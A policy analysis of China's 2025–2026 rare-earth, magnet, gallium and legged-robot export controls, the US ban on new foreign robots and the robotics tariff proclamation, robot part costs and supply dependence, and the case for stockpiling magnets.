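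In chipmaking, lithography machines use magnets to position wafers precisely, and yttrium coatings protect the inside of the machines that etch the wafers. Yttrium also protects jet engines from heat. The United States imports all of its yttrium, and the Center on Global Energy Policy found that Chinese shipments of yttrium oxide to the United States fell by about 75 percent in 2025. They began to recover only in March 2026.

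Missiles and fighter jets also need rare-earth magnets, in the motors that move fins and other control surfaces. The quantities are small, but Chinese officials are least willing to license these uses. In a long war over Taiwan, this could slow the replacement of American weapons.

Magnet import figures understate American dependence on China because they leave out magnets inside finished goods. The United States imported about 450,000 electric cars in 2025. If each car had one motor containing 1–2 kilograms of magnets, the cars contained 450–900 tonnes in total. Direct magnet imports from China average a little under 7,000 tonnes a year. Appliances, electronics and other vehicles add to the indirect imports. China can therefore also hurt American buyers by refusing to license magnet exports to a German or Mexican factory.

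### The April 2025 licences

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule also covered magnets containing them. The list did not include neodymium, so a neodymium magnet without dysprosium or terbium should have needed no licence.

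Customs officers held many of those magnets as well. SMM (2025) explains that all rare-earth magnets share one customs code, so officers could not tell from the code which ones the rule covered. They asked for proof of what the magnets contained and kept the goods until they had an answer. Some of the damage may have come from bureaucratic confusion rather than policy, though Beijing could probably have cleared it up faster if it had wanted to.

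China's magnet exports fell by half in April and by half again in May, to their lowest level since February 2020, according to GDN Online. A buyer whose deliveries fell at the same rate would have used up about 1.3 months' worth of stock by the end of May. Several European car-parts plants stopped in early June, and European chip firms warned that they were weeks from stopping too, according to Reuters' *Chinas rare earth exports jump 23pc in May despite export curbs*. Ford had already paused production at a Chicago plant in May, and Suzuki had stopped making one of its small cars in Japan. The timing suggests these firms held only a month or two of stock, including magnets already at sea.

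On 22 April, Elon Musk told investors that the controls had affected production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, which uses the magnets in the actuators that move its arm joints. Tesla was trying to get a licence, and Chinese officials wanted assurances that the magnets would not go into weapons. Beijing would also have learned something about Tesla's robot programme from the application.

The Optimus episode is the clearest case so far of a mineral control slowing an AI product, but nobody outside Tesla knows how long the delay was. Musk still predicted thousands of working robots by the end of 2025. Tesla missed that target, and later press reports mainly attributed the miss to problems with the robot's hands.

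Exports recovered after the US and China reached an agreement in June. The table uses Chinese customs figures from *China rare earth magnet exports jump 158% after trade truce*, Profit (2025), Lv and Jackson's *China’s October rare earth magnet exports fall, but US shipments surge*, *China’s rare earth exports rise, shipments to US fall* and *China’s rare earth magnet exports fall 1.6% in March*. The March 2025 figures and the US figures for August and September are calculated from percentage changes in later reports.

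| Month | Magnet exports to all countries (tonnes) | To the United States (tonnes) | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 5,320 | 585 | 11% |
| May 2025 | 1,238 | 46 | 4% |
| June 2025 | 3,188 | 353 | 11% |
| August 2025 | 6,146 | 590 | 10% |
| September 2025 | 5,774 | 420 | 7% |
| October 2025 | 5,473 | 656 | 12% |
| January–February 2026, average | 5,380 | 497 | 9% |
| March 2026 | 5,238 | 406 | 8% |

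China's controls reduced its magnet exports to the United States, its main opponent, more sharply than to other countries. In May 2025 the United States received 8 percent of what it had received in March, while the rest of the world received 25 percent.

### The October rules and the Busan truce

On 9 October 2025 China announced much broader controls, adding five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), processing equipment and some battery materials. From 1 December, a company outside China would also have needed a Chinese licence to export many goods in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the value. This requirement closely resembles the American rule for foreign chips made with American technology.

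Under the rules, officials would decide case by case whether to allow exports of rare earths for making chips of 14 nm or below, for some advanced memory and for AI research with possible military uses. Baskaran (2025), in *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, warned that the restrictions put both weapons and chips at risk. The rules would have been hard to enforce, because a company in Germany, for example, may not know where the rare earths in a tiny motor came from. But a company that depended on Chinese magnets could hardly ignore them.

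Trump responded by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff. He and Xi Jinping then met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October measures for a year, and the White House said Beijing would issue general licences for American companies and their suppliers. Lv and Jackson reported that China was designing a faster licensing system but that industry sources did not expect a complete rollback.

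The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. China's commerce ministry extended it by two months on 9 November 2026, the day before it was due to end, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The Global Trade Alert database also records an extension to January. The suspension never covered the April 2025 licensing requirements, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), so dysprosium, terbium and magnets containing them still need approval.

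### Gallium and germanium

China also restricts exports of gallium and germanium, two minor metals used in electronics. Gallium goes into radar and power chips, and germanium into optical fibre and infrared lenses. China makes nearly all of the world's new gallium, which refiners recover as a by-product of aluminium production. It began requiring export licences for both metals in August 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. According to USCC, both steps were retaliation for American chip controls.

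These metals give Beijing less leverage than magnets do. The United States uses only about 20 tonnes of gallium a year, so a large reserve would be easy to store. Aluminium refineries outside China can also add equipment to recover gallium. China has suspended its ban on exporting these metals to the United States until 27 January 2027, but not a separate ban on sales to military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

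| Chinese measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths and related magnets | in force since April 2025 |
| Five more rare earths, processing equipment, battery materials | suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Licences for foreign goods with traces of Chinese rare earths | suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Licences for gallium and germanium | in force since August 2023 |
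| Ban on gallium and germanium for the United States | suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use goods for American military users | in force |

### Pressure during the truce

Even during the truce, China restricted supplies to chosen buyers. In January 2026 it tightened controls on exports to Japan of goods with possible military uses, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi commented on Taiwan, and the next month it blacklisted twenty Japanese companies. Magnet exports to Japan were 52 percent lower in July than a year earlier and 17 percent lower in August, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). SMM reported that China had almost stopped issuing licences for high-performance magnets.

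Japan had spent fifteen years preparing for Chinese controls on rare earths. The Center on Global Energy Policy estimates that it still relies on China for about 70 percent of its rare-earth supply chain, while the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission puts the figure at 60 percent. Japan is the world's second-largest maker of neodymium magnets, but its magnet factories help it much less if they can't get dysprosium.

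In June 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods, including rare earths and magnets, to ten American companies. They include MP Materials, which operates the Mountain Pass mine, and USA Rare Earth, which makes magnets (Sadden, S&P Global, 2026). Both are building the industry that Washington hopes will replace Chinese supply. If they need Chinese materials or equipment to do so, the ban could delay that replacement, which would be worth far more to China than the lost sales.

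Shipments to American buyers as a whole also fell, to 512 tonnes in August 2026, 13 percent below a year earlier, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). The research firm Capital Economics thought China was testing the truce by approving licences more slowly. Weaker demand could explain part of the fall, and monthly figures are volatile. But according to Jingyue Hsiao's *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (2026), China's worldwide exports had reached a record in the first half of the year, so its factories were not short of magnets to sell.

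### What the controls won and what they cost

Washington eased several trade restrictions to restore the supply of magnets. After the June 2025 agreement, it lifted restrictions on selling China chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane. In July it let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 accelerator to China, a decision American officials linked to the magnet talks. At Busan it agreed to halve a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods and to suspend for a year a rule that extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

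Nearly all of these measures were less than a year old. The controls on the best accelerators, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools stayed in place, so Beijing was better at stopping new restrictions than at removing old ones. But Washington still introduced its rule on remote access to chips on 19 November 2026, with less than two months of the suspension left. Beijing nevertheless extended its suspension of the gallium ban five days later. It may be saving its response for January, or it may want the wider trade deal more than retaliation.

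The controls cost Chinese magnet makers surprisingly little. According to Lv and Jackson, exports in the first ten months of 2025 were 5.2 percent, or about 2,500 tonnes, lower than a year earlier. At roughly $50 a kilogram, the lost exports were worth $125 million. Nvidia, by comparison, wrote off $4.5 billion in one quarter when Washington stopped its H20 sales. Some Chinese firms surely suffered in May, but most of their customers had no other supplier and came back in the summer.

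Some buyers have become more dependent on China as a result. SMM reports that carmakers such as Toyota increasingly import finished motors from China instead of magnets. This avoids the magnet licences but moves motor production to China, and Beijing could require export licences for motors too.

Governments and companies outside China are funding alternative supplies. The US government has put $1.4 billion into USA Rare Earth and $400 million into MP Materials, and in June the G7 countries agreed to get less than 60 percent of their rare earths and magnets from any single outside supplier by 2030. Lynas and the Korean company JS Link have started work on a magnet plant in Malaysia that will make 3,000 tonnes a year, about as much as China exports in 17 days. New plants could weaken Beijing's position in ordinary magnets within several years, but most of them do little to reduce reliance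 on China for dysprosium and terbium.

New rare earth projects outside China depend on high prices, which would fall if China relaxed its export controls. Experts told S&P Global that lower prices could make some of these projects unprofitable, although one thought they would survive if governments guaranteed a minimum price. Without such support, China might harm these projects more by approving exports freely than by blocking exports.

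## Robot parts, Chinese suppliers and trade limits on both sides

Besides magnets, China makes other robot parts in large numbers and sells them for less than its competitors do. In 2026 the US and Chinese governments began to restrict trade in robots. The United States stopped authorising new foreign models for sale, and China announced export licences for some of its robots. Neither government has yet restricted most of the parts in a humanoid robot, although American robot makers depend on China more for parts than for finished robots.

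### Inside a humanoid robot

The Optimus humanoid robot that Tesla showed in 2022 had 28 joints, not counting those in the hands. An actuator moves each joint. It contains a motor, gears or a screw, an encoder that measures the joint's position, and electronics that control the current. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts actuators at 40–60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, and cameras and other sensors at 10–20 percent.

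Half of those 28 actuators rotate, and the other half push and pull. Small motors spin fast but weakly, so a rotating actuator usually needs a reducer, a set of gears that gives up speed for turning force, or torque. Many robot makers use a compact type called a strain wave gear. The motor turns an oval plug inside a thin steel cup, which presses the teeth on the outside of the cup against a rigid ring. The ring has slightly more teeth than the cup, and a full turn of the plug moves the cup by only the difference. The reduction is

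R = n / (m − n),

where n is the number of teeth on the cup and m the number on the ring. With 200 and 202 teeth, R is 100. A motor running at 3,000 turns a minute then moves the joint at 30, and a torque of 1.5 newton metres (N·m) becomes about 110 if friction takes a quarter.

The cup bends with every turn of the motor, so small flaws in the steel can ruin it. Harmonic Drive Systems of Japan has had decades to refine the metal and the shape of the teeth. Leaderdrive, in Suzhou, China, sells similar gears for less. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* describes Chinese parts makers as still trying to close a gap in precision by using new materials and improving their manufacturing.

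Linear actuators often use planetary roller screws, in which threaded rollers around a threaded shaft turn the motor's rotation into straight-line movement. The rollers share the load, so a slim screw can support a heavy robot, but the threads must be ground to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. Swiss and German companies have long led in making these screws, and many of the best grinding machines come from Europe and Japan. Designers can avoid the screws by using rotating actuators instead, as Unitree, a leading Chinese robot maker, does throughout its humanoids.

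| Part | Main producing countries | Replacing a Chinese supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | China, Japan, Germany, Switzerland | fairly easy, except for the magnets |
| Strain wave gears | Japan, China, Germany | possible now, hard for very large orders |
| Roller screws | Switzerland, Germany, China | hard for large orders, because few factories can grind them |
| Cameras and motion sensors | Japan, Germany, United States | easy |
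| Lidar (laser distance sensors) | China | moderate; some robots use only cameras |
| Battery cells | China, South Korea, Japan | easy for the cell, months for a finished battery |
| Main computer | United States (design), Taiwan and South Korea (manufacture) | rarely needed |
| Hands | China, with smaller makers in Britain and South Korea | hard, because each design is different |

The last column is a judgement, since nobody has tested most of these substitutions at scale. Hands are probably the least settled part. Each one has many tiny motors, plus joints or cables and touch sensors, and wears out quickly in factory work. The best small motors come from Switzerland and Germany, while Chinese firms sell complete hands for several thousand dollars.

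China depends on American technology for the computers in its robots. Unitree has sold versions of its G1 humanoid with Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for running AI models inside a machine. Washington could restrict exports of these computers too, but they are much easier to make than data-centre accelerators, and Chinese companies already make weaker alternatives.

### What Chinese parts save

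Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for one Optimus Gen 2, the model Tesla showed in late 2023, would cost about $46,000 from Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026) repeats both figures, and the investment newsletter *Humanoid Buy #2* (Trader Joe, 2026) dates the estimate to 2025. Actuators account for about $22,000 of the lower total and $58,000 of the higher one. The remaining parts rise from $24,000 to $73,000, a slightly larger proportional increase. Matching Chinese prices for actuators alone would therefore close less than half of the gap.

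Tesla doesn't publish what it pays for parts, so this is an outsider's estimate of one design. It also uses prices from a time when most suppliers outside China made robot parts in small batches. Larger orders would probably lower the $131,000 considerably, although Chinese prices are falling too. Unitree's robots sell for about $25,000 on average, with a gross margin of roughly 60 percent, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). That implies a production cost of about $10,000. These robots are mostly smaller and simpler than Optimus, but the figure shows how quickly a 2025 estimate can go out of date.

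The $85,000 difference would cost a company an extra $4.25 an hour if it used the robot for 4,000 hours a year over five years. That could decide whether a warehouse buys a robot or hires a person. But an army that wanted a few thousand robots could easily afford the extra cost.

### Where companies make and install robots

Nearly all factory robots are arms bolted to the floor, not humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new factory robots worldwide in 2024.

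| Country | Factory robots installed in 2024 | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| China | 295,000 | 54% |
| Japan | 44,500 | 8% |
| United States | 34,200 | 6% |
| South Korea | 30,600 | 6% |
| Germany | 27,000 | 5% |

US robot installations rose to almost 38,500 in 2025 (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*), but China had installed more than seven times that number in 2024.

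Factories in China, the world's largest robot market, used to buy most of their robots from abroad. By 2024 Chinese makers had 57 percent of their home market, or about 168,000 robots. According to an export guide published by China's Commerce Ministry in March 2026, Chinese robot exports rose 52 percent in 2025 to $1.74 billion, and the country's trade in robots moved from deficit to surplus.

Many of those imports came from Japan, where FANUC and Yaskawa make robot arms and Nabtesco makes the heavy-duty reducers used in many arms across brands. Germany is strong in bearings, screws, measuring devices and factory software. Its best-known robot maker, KUKA, has belonged to the Chinese appliance company Midea since 2017, so buying from a German factory does not always avoid Beijing's influence. South Korea makes batteries and memory chips and uses more robots per factory worker than any other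 country. The Korean carmaker Hyundai controls Boston Dynamics, the American company that makes the robot dog Spot and the humanoid Atlas.

The United States therefore has good suppliers of ordinary factory arms in allied countries, but Chinese firms make most humanoids. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025. Three Chinese firms, AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech, made about 80 percent of them, while Tesla and its American rivals Figure and Agility shipped roughly 150 each. These figures count robots by the maker's nationality, and many of the robots went to laboratories, exhibitions and training centres instead of production lines.

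Morgan Stanley expects the Chinese humanoid market to grow from $2 billion in 2026 to $15 billion in 2030, with annual shipments reaching 446,000, according to Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). The bank first forecast 14,000 robots for 2026, then doubled that figure and raised it again in June. If each of 446,000 robots needed 14 strain wave gears, robot makers would have to buy 6.2 million a year. McKinsey finds that suppliers of many critical parts are still in the early stages of preparing for large-scale production. China is ahead, but no country has yet built most of the capacity a mass market would need.

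China is often said to hold 63 percent of the humanoid robot supply chain. The figure comes from Morgan Stanley's *Humanoid 100*, a map of listed companies, according to CIW's *China Holds 63% of Global Humanoid Robot Supply Chain*. The same source gives Chinese companies 45 percent of the "body" segment, which includes actuators and magnets. A map of companies is a poor guide to leverage because it can't show how long a buyer would need to replace a supplier.

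### Why robots are a security matter

The American government's broadest concern is wartime production. President Trump's October proclamation on robots, which Stan summarises, says that the United States needs robots and industrial machinery to build aircraft, ships and munitions, and that all 16 of its critical infrastructure sectors use them. Existing machines would keep running if imports stopped, but a factory trying to double its missile output would be in trouble if it could not get new machines or spare parts. Since most factory robots in the United States come from Japan and Europe, a Chinese embargo would do limited damage unless it also stopped the motors and magnets that Japanese and European robot makers buy.

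Armed forces also use robots directly. Soldiers send ground robots ahead to look for explosives, and small drones have become basic equipment in Ukraine. Drones and humanoids share many suppliers of motors, batteries, sensors and magnets, so a country with a large civilian robot industry can expand military production sooner.

Robots also pose dangers through data collection and remote control. A walking robot carries cameras and microphones through homes and factories, and its owner usually connects it to the internet for software updates. According to the FCC, the agencies behind the July ban warned that hostile actors could use robots to watch Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots".

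Researchers have found security weaknesses in Unitree's robots. In 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the Go1 robot dog had an undocumented remote-access service, which let someone with the right key see through its cameras and control it. The security firm Alias Robotics found that the G1 humanoid sent information about its condition to servers in China every five minutes without telling the owner. These findings don't show that the Chinese government used the remote access or the data, but a robot can be open to criminals and spies even if its manufacturer was only careless.

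### Skydio's batteries

In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. The sanctions barred Chinese organisations from doing business with the company. Skydio had moved most of its supply chain out of China but still bought its batteries there. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials visited Skydio's suppliers and told them to stop supplying it.

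Skydio told customers that it did not expect batteries from new suppliers until the spring of 2025 and would supply only one battery with each drone until then. Drone crews normally carry several batteries and swap them. A crew with one has to land and wait for it to recharge, so it can fly the drone for much less of the day.

Battery cells are among the easier robot parts to replace, and South Korean and Japanese companies make good ones. Skydio still needed about six months to switch batteries, because a drone battery has to fit the aircraft and communicate with its electronics, and the company had to test the new one for flight safety. A robot maker that lost its supplier of hands or roller screws would probably need longer.

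Skydio was also a convenient target because its purchases were tiny by the standards of China's battery industry, so Beijing gave up very little revenue, and because its drones went to soldiers and police forces. The case is weaker evidence of whether China would cut off a customer as large as Tesla, but it led other American drone makers to check their products more carefully for Chinese parts.

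Beijing used the method again in June 2026, when it barred ten American firms from receiving dual-use goods. Besides the rare-earth companies already mentioned, they included Red Cat, its subsidiary Teal Drones and the robotics company Jaia, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). Teal had beaten Skydio to a US Army contract for small reconnaissance drones in November 2024. Xinhua's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reports that the ban took effect the day it was announced, which gave the companies no time to build up stock.

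### The July ban on new foreign robots

The FCC added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List on 28 July 2026, at the same time as inverters. The category covers mobile robots, including humanoids, robot dogs and wheeled robots that carry goods around warehouses. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 30)* (2026) describes them as robots weighing more than 2 kilograms that use sensors, a network connection and AI software to find their own way. CAICT's *United States*, a summary by a Chinese government research institute, adds that a device must meet every condition in the definition. A factory arm bolted to the floor is not covered because it doesn't move around.

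As with inverters, the entry bars only new models and exempts federal purchases. It applies to manufacturers from any country, so a new German or South Korean robot is restricted in the same way as a Chinese one.

Robot makers can seek conditional approval only from the Department of War, which grants it after finding that a device or class of devices poses no unacceptable risk. Dao Insights' *US blocks new foreign-made humanoid robots* notes that suppliers now have to prove their machines are safe. Proving this should be easier for a company in an allied country than for Unitree, though a small European start-up may not have the staff or money to try.

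The ban will hurt Chinese companies more later than it does now. The exemption that lets inverter makers keep updating authorised devices until at least January 2029 also covers robots, according to Han Kun, a Chinese law firm. A humanoid's abilities depend heavily on its software, so an older model can still improve for a while. But Chinese firms bring out new hardware quickly, and by 2028 American customers could be choosing among machines several years behind those on sale elsewhere.

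American researchers are among the first people hurt by the import ban. Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026) reports that American software developers rely heavily on Chinese robots to develop AI for machines that act in the physical world. A university laboratory can buy a G1 from about $16,000, but it can't easily buy an Optimus because Tesla has kept most of them for its own use. Hürriyet Daily News' *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* adds that most humanoids sold in the United States come from other countries, particularly China.

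American robot makers benefit from weaker competition at home, and they can keep buying foreign parts. The FCC's earlier action on drones covered critical components as well as complete aircraft, whereas the robot entry covers only the complete device. One could defend restricting complete robots first, since a ban on Chinese actuators would have hurt American firms immediately, but the rule gives these firms no direct reason to change suppliers.

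### The October proclamation

The second American measure covers far more products but restricts none of them yet. On 28 October Trump signed the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), a proclamation that sets no tariff and names no country. In it he accepted a Commerce Department finding under Section 232 that imports of these goods threaten national security, and ordered Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer to negotiate with whichever trading partners they choose. They have until 26 April 2027, 180 days after the signing, to report on their progress.

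If the talks fail, Trump can turn to tariffs, quotas, fees or a programme to encourage investment in American production. Importers already pay some duty on industrial robots, which Green Worldwide's *Section 232 Tariff Reductions for Agricultural, HVAC and Mobile Industrial Equipment* lists among the products covered by existing tariffs on goods containing steel.

The Commerce Department opened the investigation on 2 September 2025 and had 270 days, until 30 May 2026, to report to Trump. He received the report within the 90 days before his proclamation, so no earlier than 30 July, which made it at least two months late. The process took 421 days, nearly three times as long as the copper case. In *Trump administration initiates Section 232 investigation on robotics and industrial machinery*, White & Case had expected that import restrictions could arrive by spring 2026.

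Cost was probably one reason for caution. The investigation covered robots, computer-controlled cutting and grinding machines, presses, furnaces and laser cutters, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Yam News, summarising trade-press reports, says the United States produced about $86 billion of this equipment in 2024, while factories using such machines shipped goods worth about $7.1 trillion. A tariff that helped the equipment makers could raise costs for factories whose output is worth more than eighty times as much.

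A tariff on imported machine tools could defeat its own purpose. An American company that wants to make roller screws needs precision grinding machines, many of them from Germany, Switzerland or Japan, and a tariff on those machines would make it more expensive to replace Chinese screws. The United States would do better to exempt the tools for making robot parts, even if it eventually taxed imported robots.

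Business groups had made a broader version of this argument. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in its *Chamber Section 232 Robotics and Industrial Machinery Comments* that tariffs on machinery from allies would lead companies to automate factories in other countries instead. Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, feared that tariffs would delay factory upgrades and new plants. The robotics trade association A3 asked for a national robotics strategy in place of tariffs, according to Robotics 24/7's *A3 urges Trump administration not to impose robotics tariffs*. These groups speak for companies that buy imported machines and would pay the tariffs, but their point about allied suppliers is hard to answer, because Japan's share of the American market is not the danger that the government describes.

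Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics told reporters that the proclamation strongly suggested the government would back a domestic supply chain. Robert Little, a former robotics executive at the components company Novanta, was most worried about American shortages of sensors, actuators and precision gears. Section 232 allows Washington to deal with these parts, which the Covered List entry doesn't cover. So far the proclamation has produced only a timetable for talks, and a company deciding whether to build an actuator factory still doesn't know what protection it would get.

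### Announcement No. 63

On 30 November, four months after the American robot ban, China's Commerce Ministry and customs administration issued Announcement No. 63, which requires exporters of certain legged robots, joints, software and technology to have a licence from 29 December 2026. The ministry had condemned the ban and warned of a response. Han Kun notes that the ministry had already published several countermeasures to the FCC's actions, including China's first national-security investigation into foreign trade.

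The rules for complete robots distinguish between machines that walk only on feet and those with wheels on their legs. A robot needs a licence if it meets any one of these conditions:

| Feature | Robots with feet | Robots with wheels on their legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with battery, at rated load | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
| Weight without battery | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
| Works reliably in heat or cold | at 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | same |
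| Communications | radio set or satellite link | same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Maximum range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Longest jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Highest obstacle it can climb | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

The announcement leaves out robots with one or two legs unless someone can join them into a machine that the rule covers. It therefore exempts nearly all humanoids, however heavy or fast. The rule mainly targets large robot dogs. Unitree lists a top speed of more than 6 metres a second (about 22 km/h) for its industrial B2, which is enough to require a licence. Its smaller Go2 weighs about 15 kilograms and is slower, so it is less likely to need one.

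A joint needs a licence only if it meets three conditions. It must produce more than 200 N·m of torque, deliver more than 100 N·m per kilogram of its weight, and be specially designed for one of the controlled robots. A humanoid's knee joint can exceed both torque limits and still be exempt because it was designed for a robot with two legs. Unitree's H1, for example, has a knee advertised at 360 N·m and 189 N·m per kilogram. The strongest rotating actuator that Tesla showed in 2022 produced 180 N·m, so it would have been exempt on torque alone.

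The sections on software and technology are much broader, because they cover every type of legged robot, including humanoids. Chinese companies will need a licence to export specially designed operating systems, simulators, cloud platforms, and systems for collecting data and training models. The technology list includes robot arms, flexible joints, sensors, navigation, decision-making and the control of robot groups. For hands, it covers only the know-how for making them, so under this announcement a Chinese supplier may need a licence to send that technology to California but not to ship a finished hand there. The only exception in the technology list is for movement-control technology used in basic research.

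This seems designed to keep the industry in China. American robot makers have encouraged Chinese suppliers to open factories in Thailand or Mexico, partly to avoid tariffs. If a supplier needs Beijing's permission to transfer joint or hand technology to its own foreign plant, officials can decide how much of the work leaves the country. Taiwan's rule on advanced chip processes has a similar purpose.

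The announcement exempts humanoid robots but controls operating systems for all legged robots, and a humanoid is useless without an operating system. It doesn't specify whether software already installed in an exempt robot needs a separate licence. If officials decided that it did, they could stop humanoid exports without changing the hardware rules.

Customs officers also have considerable discretion to delay shipments. An exporter whose product falls just below a limit has to declare that it is uncontrolled and give its exact measurements. If the officers doubt the declaration, they can hold the goods while they question it. In 2025 they held many magnets that should have needed no licence, and they could do the same to a shipment of ordinary robot joints.

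A Commerce Ministry spokesperson gave military reasons for the controls, saying the items could be used in reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and promised to approve applications that met the requirements, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). This explanation is plausible for the hardware. Chinese soldiers displayed a robot dog carrying a rifle during a 2024 exercise with Cambodia, and a range limit or a satellite link is a reasonable criterion for identifying machines an army would want. The explanation is less convincing for controls that cover the software and hands of every humanoid.

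### Who loses from the three measures

From 29 December, the two governments will treat the same product quite differently:

| Product | Leaving China | Entering the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Large robot dog, model already authorised | licence needed | allowed |
| Large robot dog, new model | licence needed | barred without conditional approval |
| Humanoid, model already authorised | no hardware licence | allowed |
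| Humanoid, new model | no hardware licence | barred without conditional approval |
| Finished humanoid actuator or hand | no hardware licence | allowed |
| Technology for making hands or flexible joints | licence needed | outside both American measures |

Unitree and other makers of large robot dogs lose the most because they face restrictions from both governments. Chinese humanoid makers lose future sales in the United States but can sell to the rest of the world. American robot companies gain a protected market and keep their supply of finished parts, although they may find it harder to learn from Chinese engineers or persuade suppliers to move. The restrictions have the least effect on trade in these parts, where China has the most leverage. Beijing may prefer to leave that trade alone while American firms grow more dependent on it, and Washington can't stop it without raising their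 costs.

### Is it worth banning finished robots?

Supporters of the ban can point to drones as a precedent. DJI, a Chinese company, sold good drones so cheaply in the 2010s that most American competitors gave up on the consumer market. When the war in Ukraine showed how many small drones an army needs, the United States had few companies able to make them in volume. Humanoids are at a much earlier stage, with only about 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025. A ban now disrupts few businesses, but one introduced after Chinese robots had filled American warehouses would be very expensive.

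The objection is that robots improve through use. Developers need machines in laboratories and workplaces to gather data and find out what breaks, and they will do less of both in a country that keeps out the cheapest robots. Chinese companies will keep learning at home, where they have the larger market. If American robots remain several times as expensive, American factories may automate more slowly, which would weaken the industrial base the October proclamation is meant to protect.

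The ban could even increase dependence on China for a time. If American companies responded by making 100,000 humanoids a year, they would save $8.5 billion a year at Morgan Stanley's prices by buying Chinese parts, and competition would push them to do so. A Chinese refusal to export actuators would delay a few development programmes today, but in several years it could close the factories of a large American robot industry.

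A finished robot poses a much greater risk of remote control and spying than a gear or a motor, so it makes sense to treat them differently. But as with inverters, rules on software and connections would reduce the risk more directly than rules on where the device is made. The US government could require independent security tests, local data storage and a way to run the robot without the manufacturer's servers. Laboratories could then keep cheap Chinese robots on isolated networks, while power stations and military bases could ban them.

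As industrial policy, the ban makes sense only if Washington also addresses the supply of parts. Allied companies are the quickest alternative to Chinese suppliers, and many already make better gears, screws and bearings, though at higher prices and in smaller numbers. The July rule makes it harder for those countries' robot makers to sell in America, and a tariff like October's could make it harder for their parts makers too. Exempting allied robots and components would do little harm to US security and would give those suppliers a larger market.

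## Stockpiles, price guarantees and supply from allies

Banning foreign robots does not by itself create new suppliers of the magnets, batteries and gears that American robots need. Governments can also buy materials in advance, guarantee new producers a price, require their contractors to buy elsewhere or help pay for plants in friendly countries. The US government now uses all of these measures for minerals and magnets, but much less for robot parts.

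### What a stockpile buys

A stockpile gives buyers time if supply is cut, and magnets are cheap to stockpile. The United States imports just under 7,000 tonnes of magnets directly from China each year, worth about $350 million at $50 a kilogram. If deliveries fell to 8 percent of normal, as they did in May 2025, a stockpile equal to a year of these imports would last 13 months. The next large American magnet plant should start up in about two years. To avoid any shortage until then, buyers would need 22 months' worth of imports in stock, or about $640 million of magnets.

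Accelerators are poorly suited to stockpiling. Enough for a 1 GW data centre might cost $20 billion, the same as 57 years of magnet imports from China. After two years in a warehouse they would be a generation or two out of date, and the owner would have done better to run them. Magnets are better suited because their designs change slowly, and coated magnets keep for decades in a dry place. Battery cells fall in between because they gradually lose capacity even when unused.

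Deciding what form of rare earths to store is harder. A finished magnet fits only the motor it was made for. Rare-earth oxide suits any magnet maker, but turning it into magnets takes metal and magnet plants, which are nearly all in China. Uncut magnet blocks are a reasonable compromise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Stockpile Gap* suggests that the government may need to store components or finished goods wherever American industry can't process the raw material.

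Some metals also spoil. Tin can slowly crumble into a grey powder in the cold, a problem known as tin pest. The International Tin Association reports that the US stockpile agency wants to reprocess 1,978 tonnes of its tin, and the association thinks tin pest is the reason.

China can also refuse to supply the reserve. Its licensing officials would have little reason to approve a large order meant to weaken their controls. An American reserve would probably have to grow slowly, through manufacturers' ordinary orders or purchases from Japan.

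### The American reserves

The older American reserve is the National Defense Stockpile, which Congress created in 1939. In 1990 it held more than ninety materials worth nearly $24 billion in today's money. The government sold most of them after the Cold War, and by March 2023 the stockpile was worth $912 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Access to Strategic and Critical Materials* found that this would cover less than half of the military's expected shortfalls in a national emergency and less than 10 percent of essential civilian ones. The planners' main scenario for such an emergency was one year of fighting followed by three years of rebuilding.

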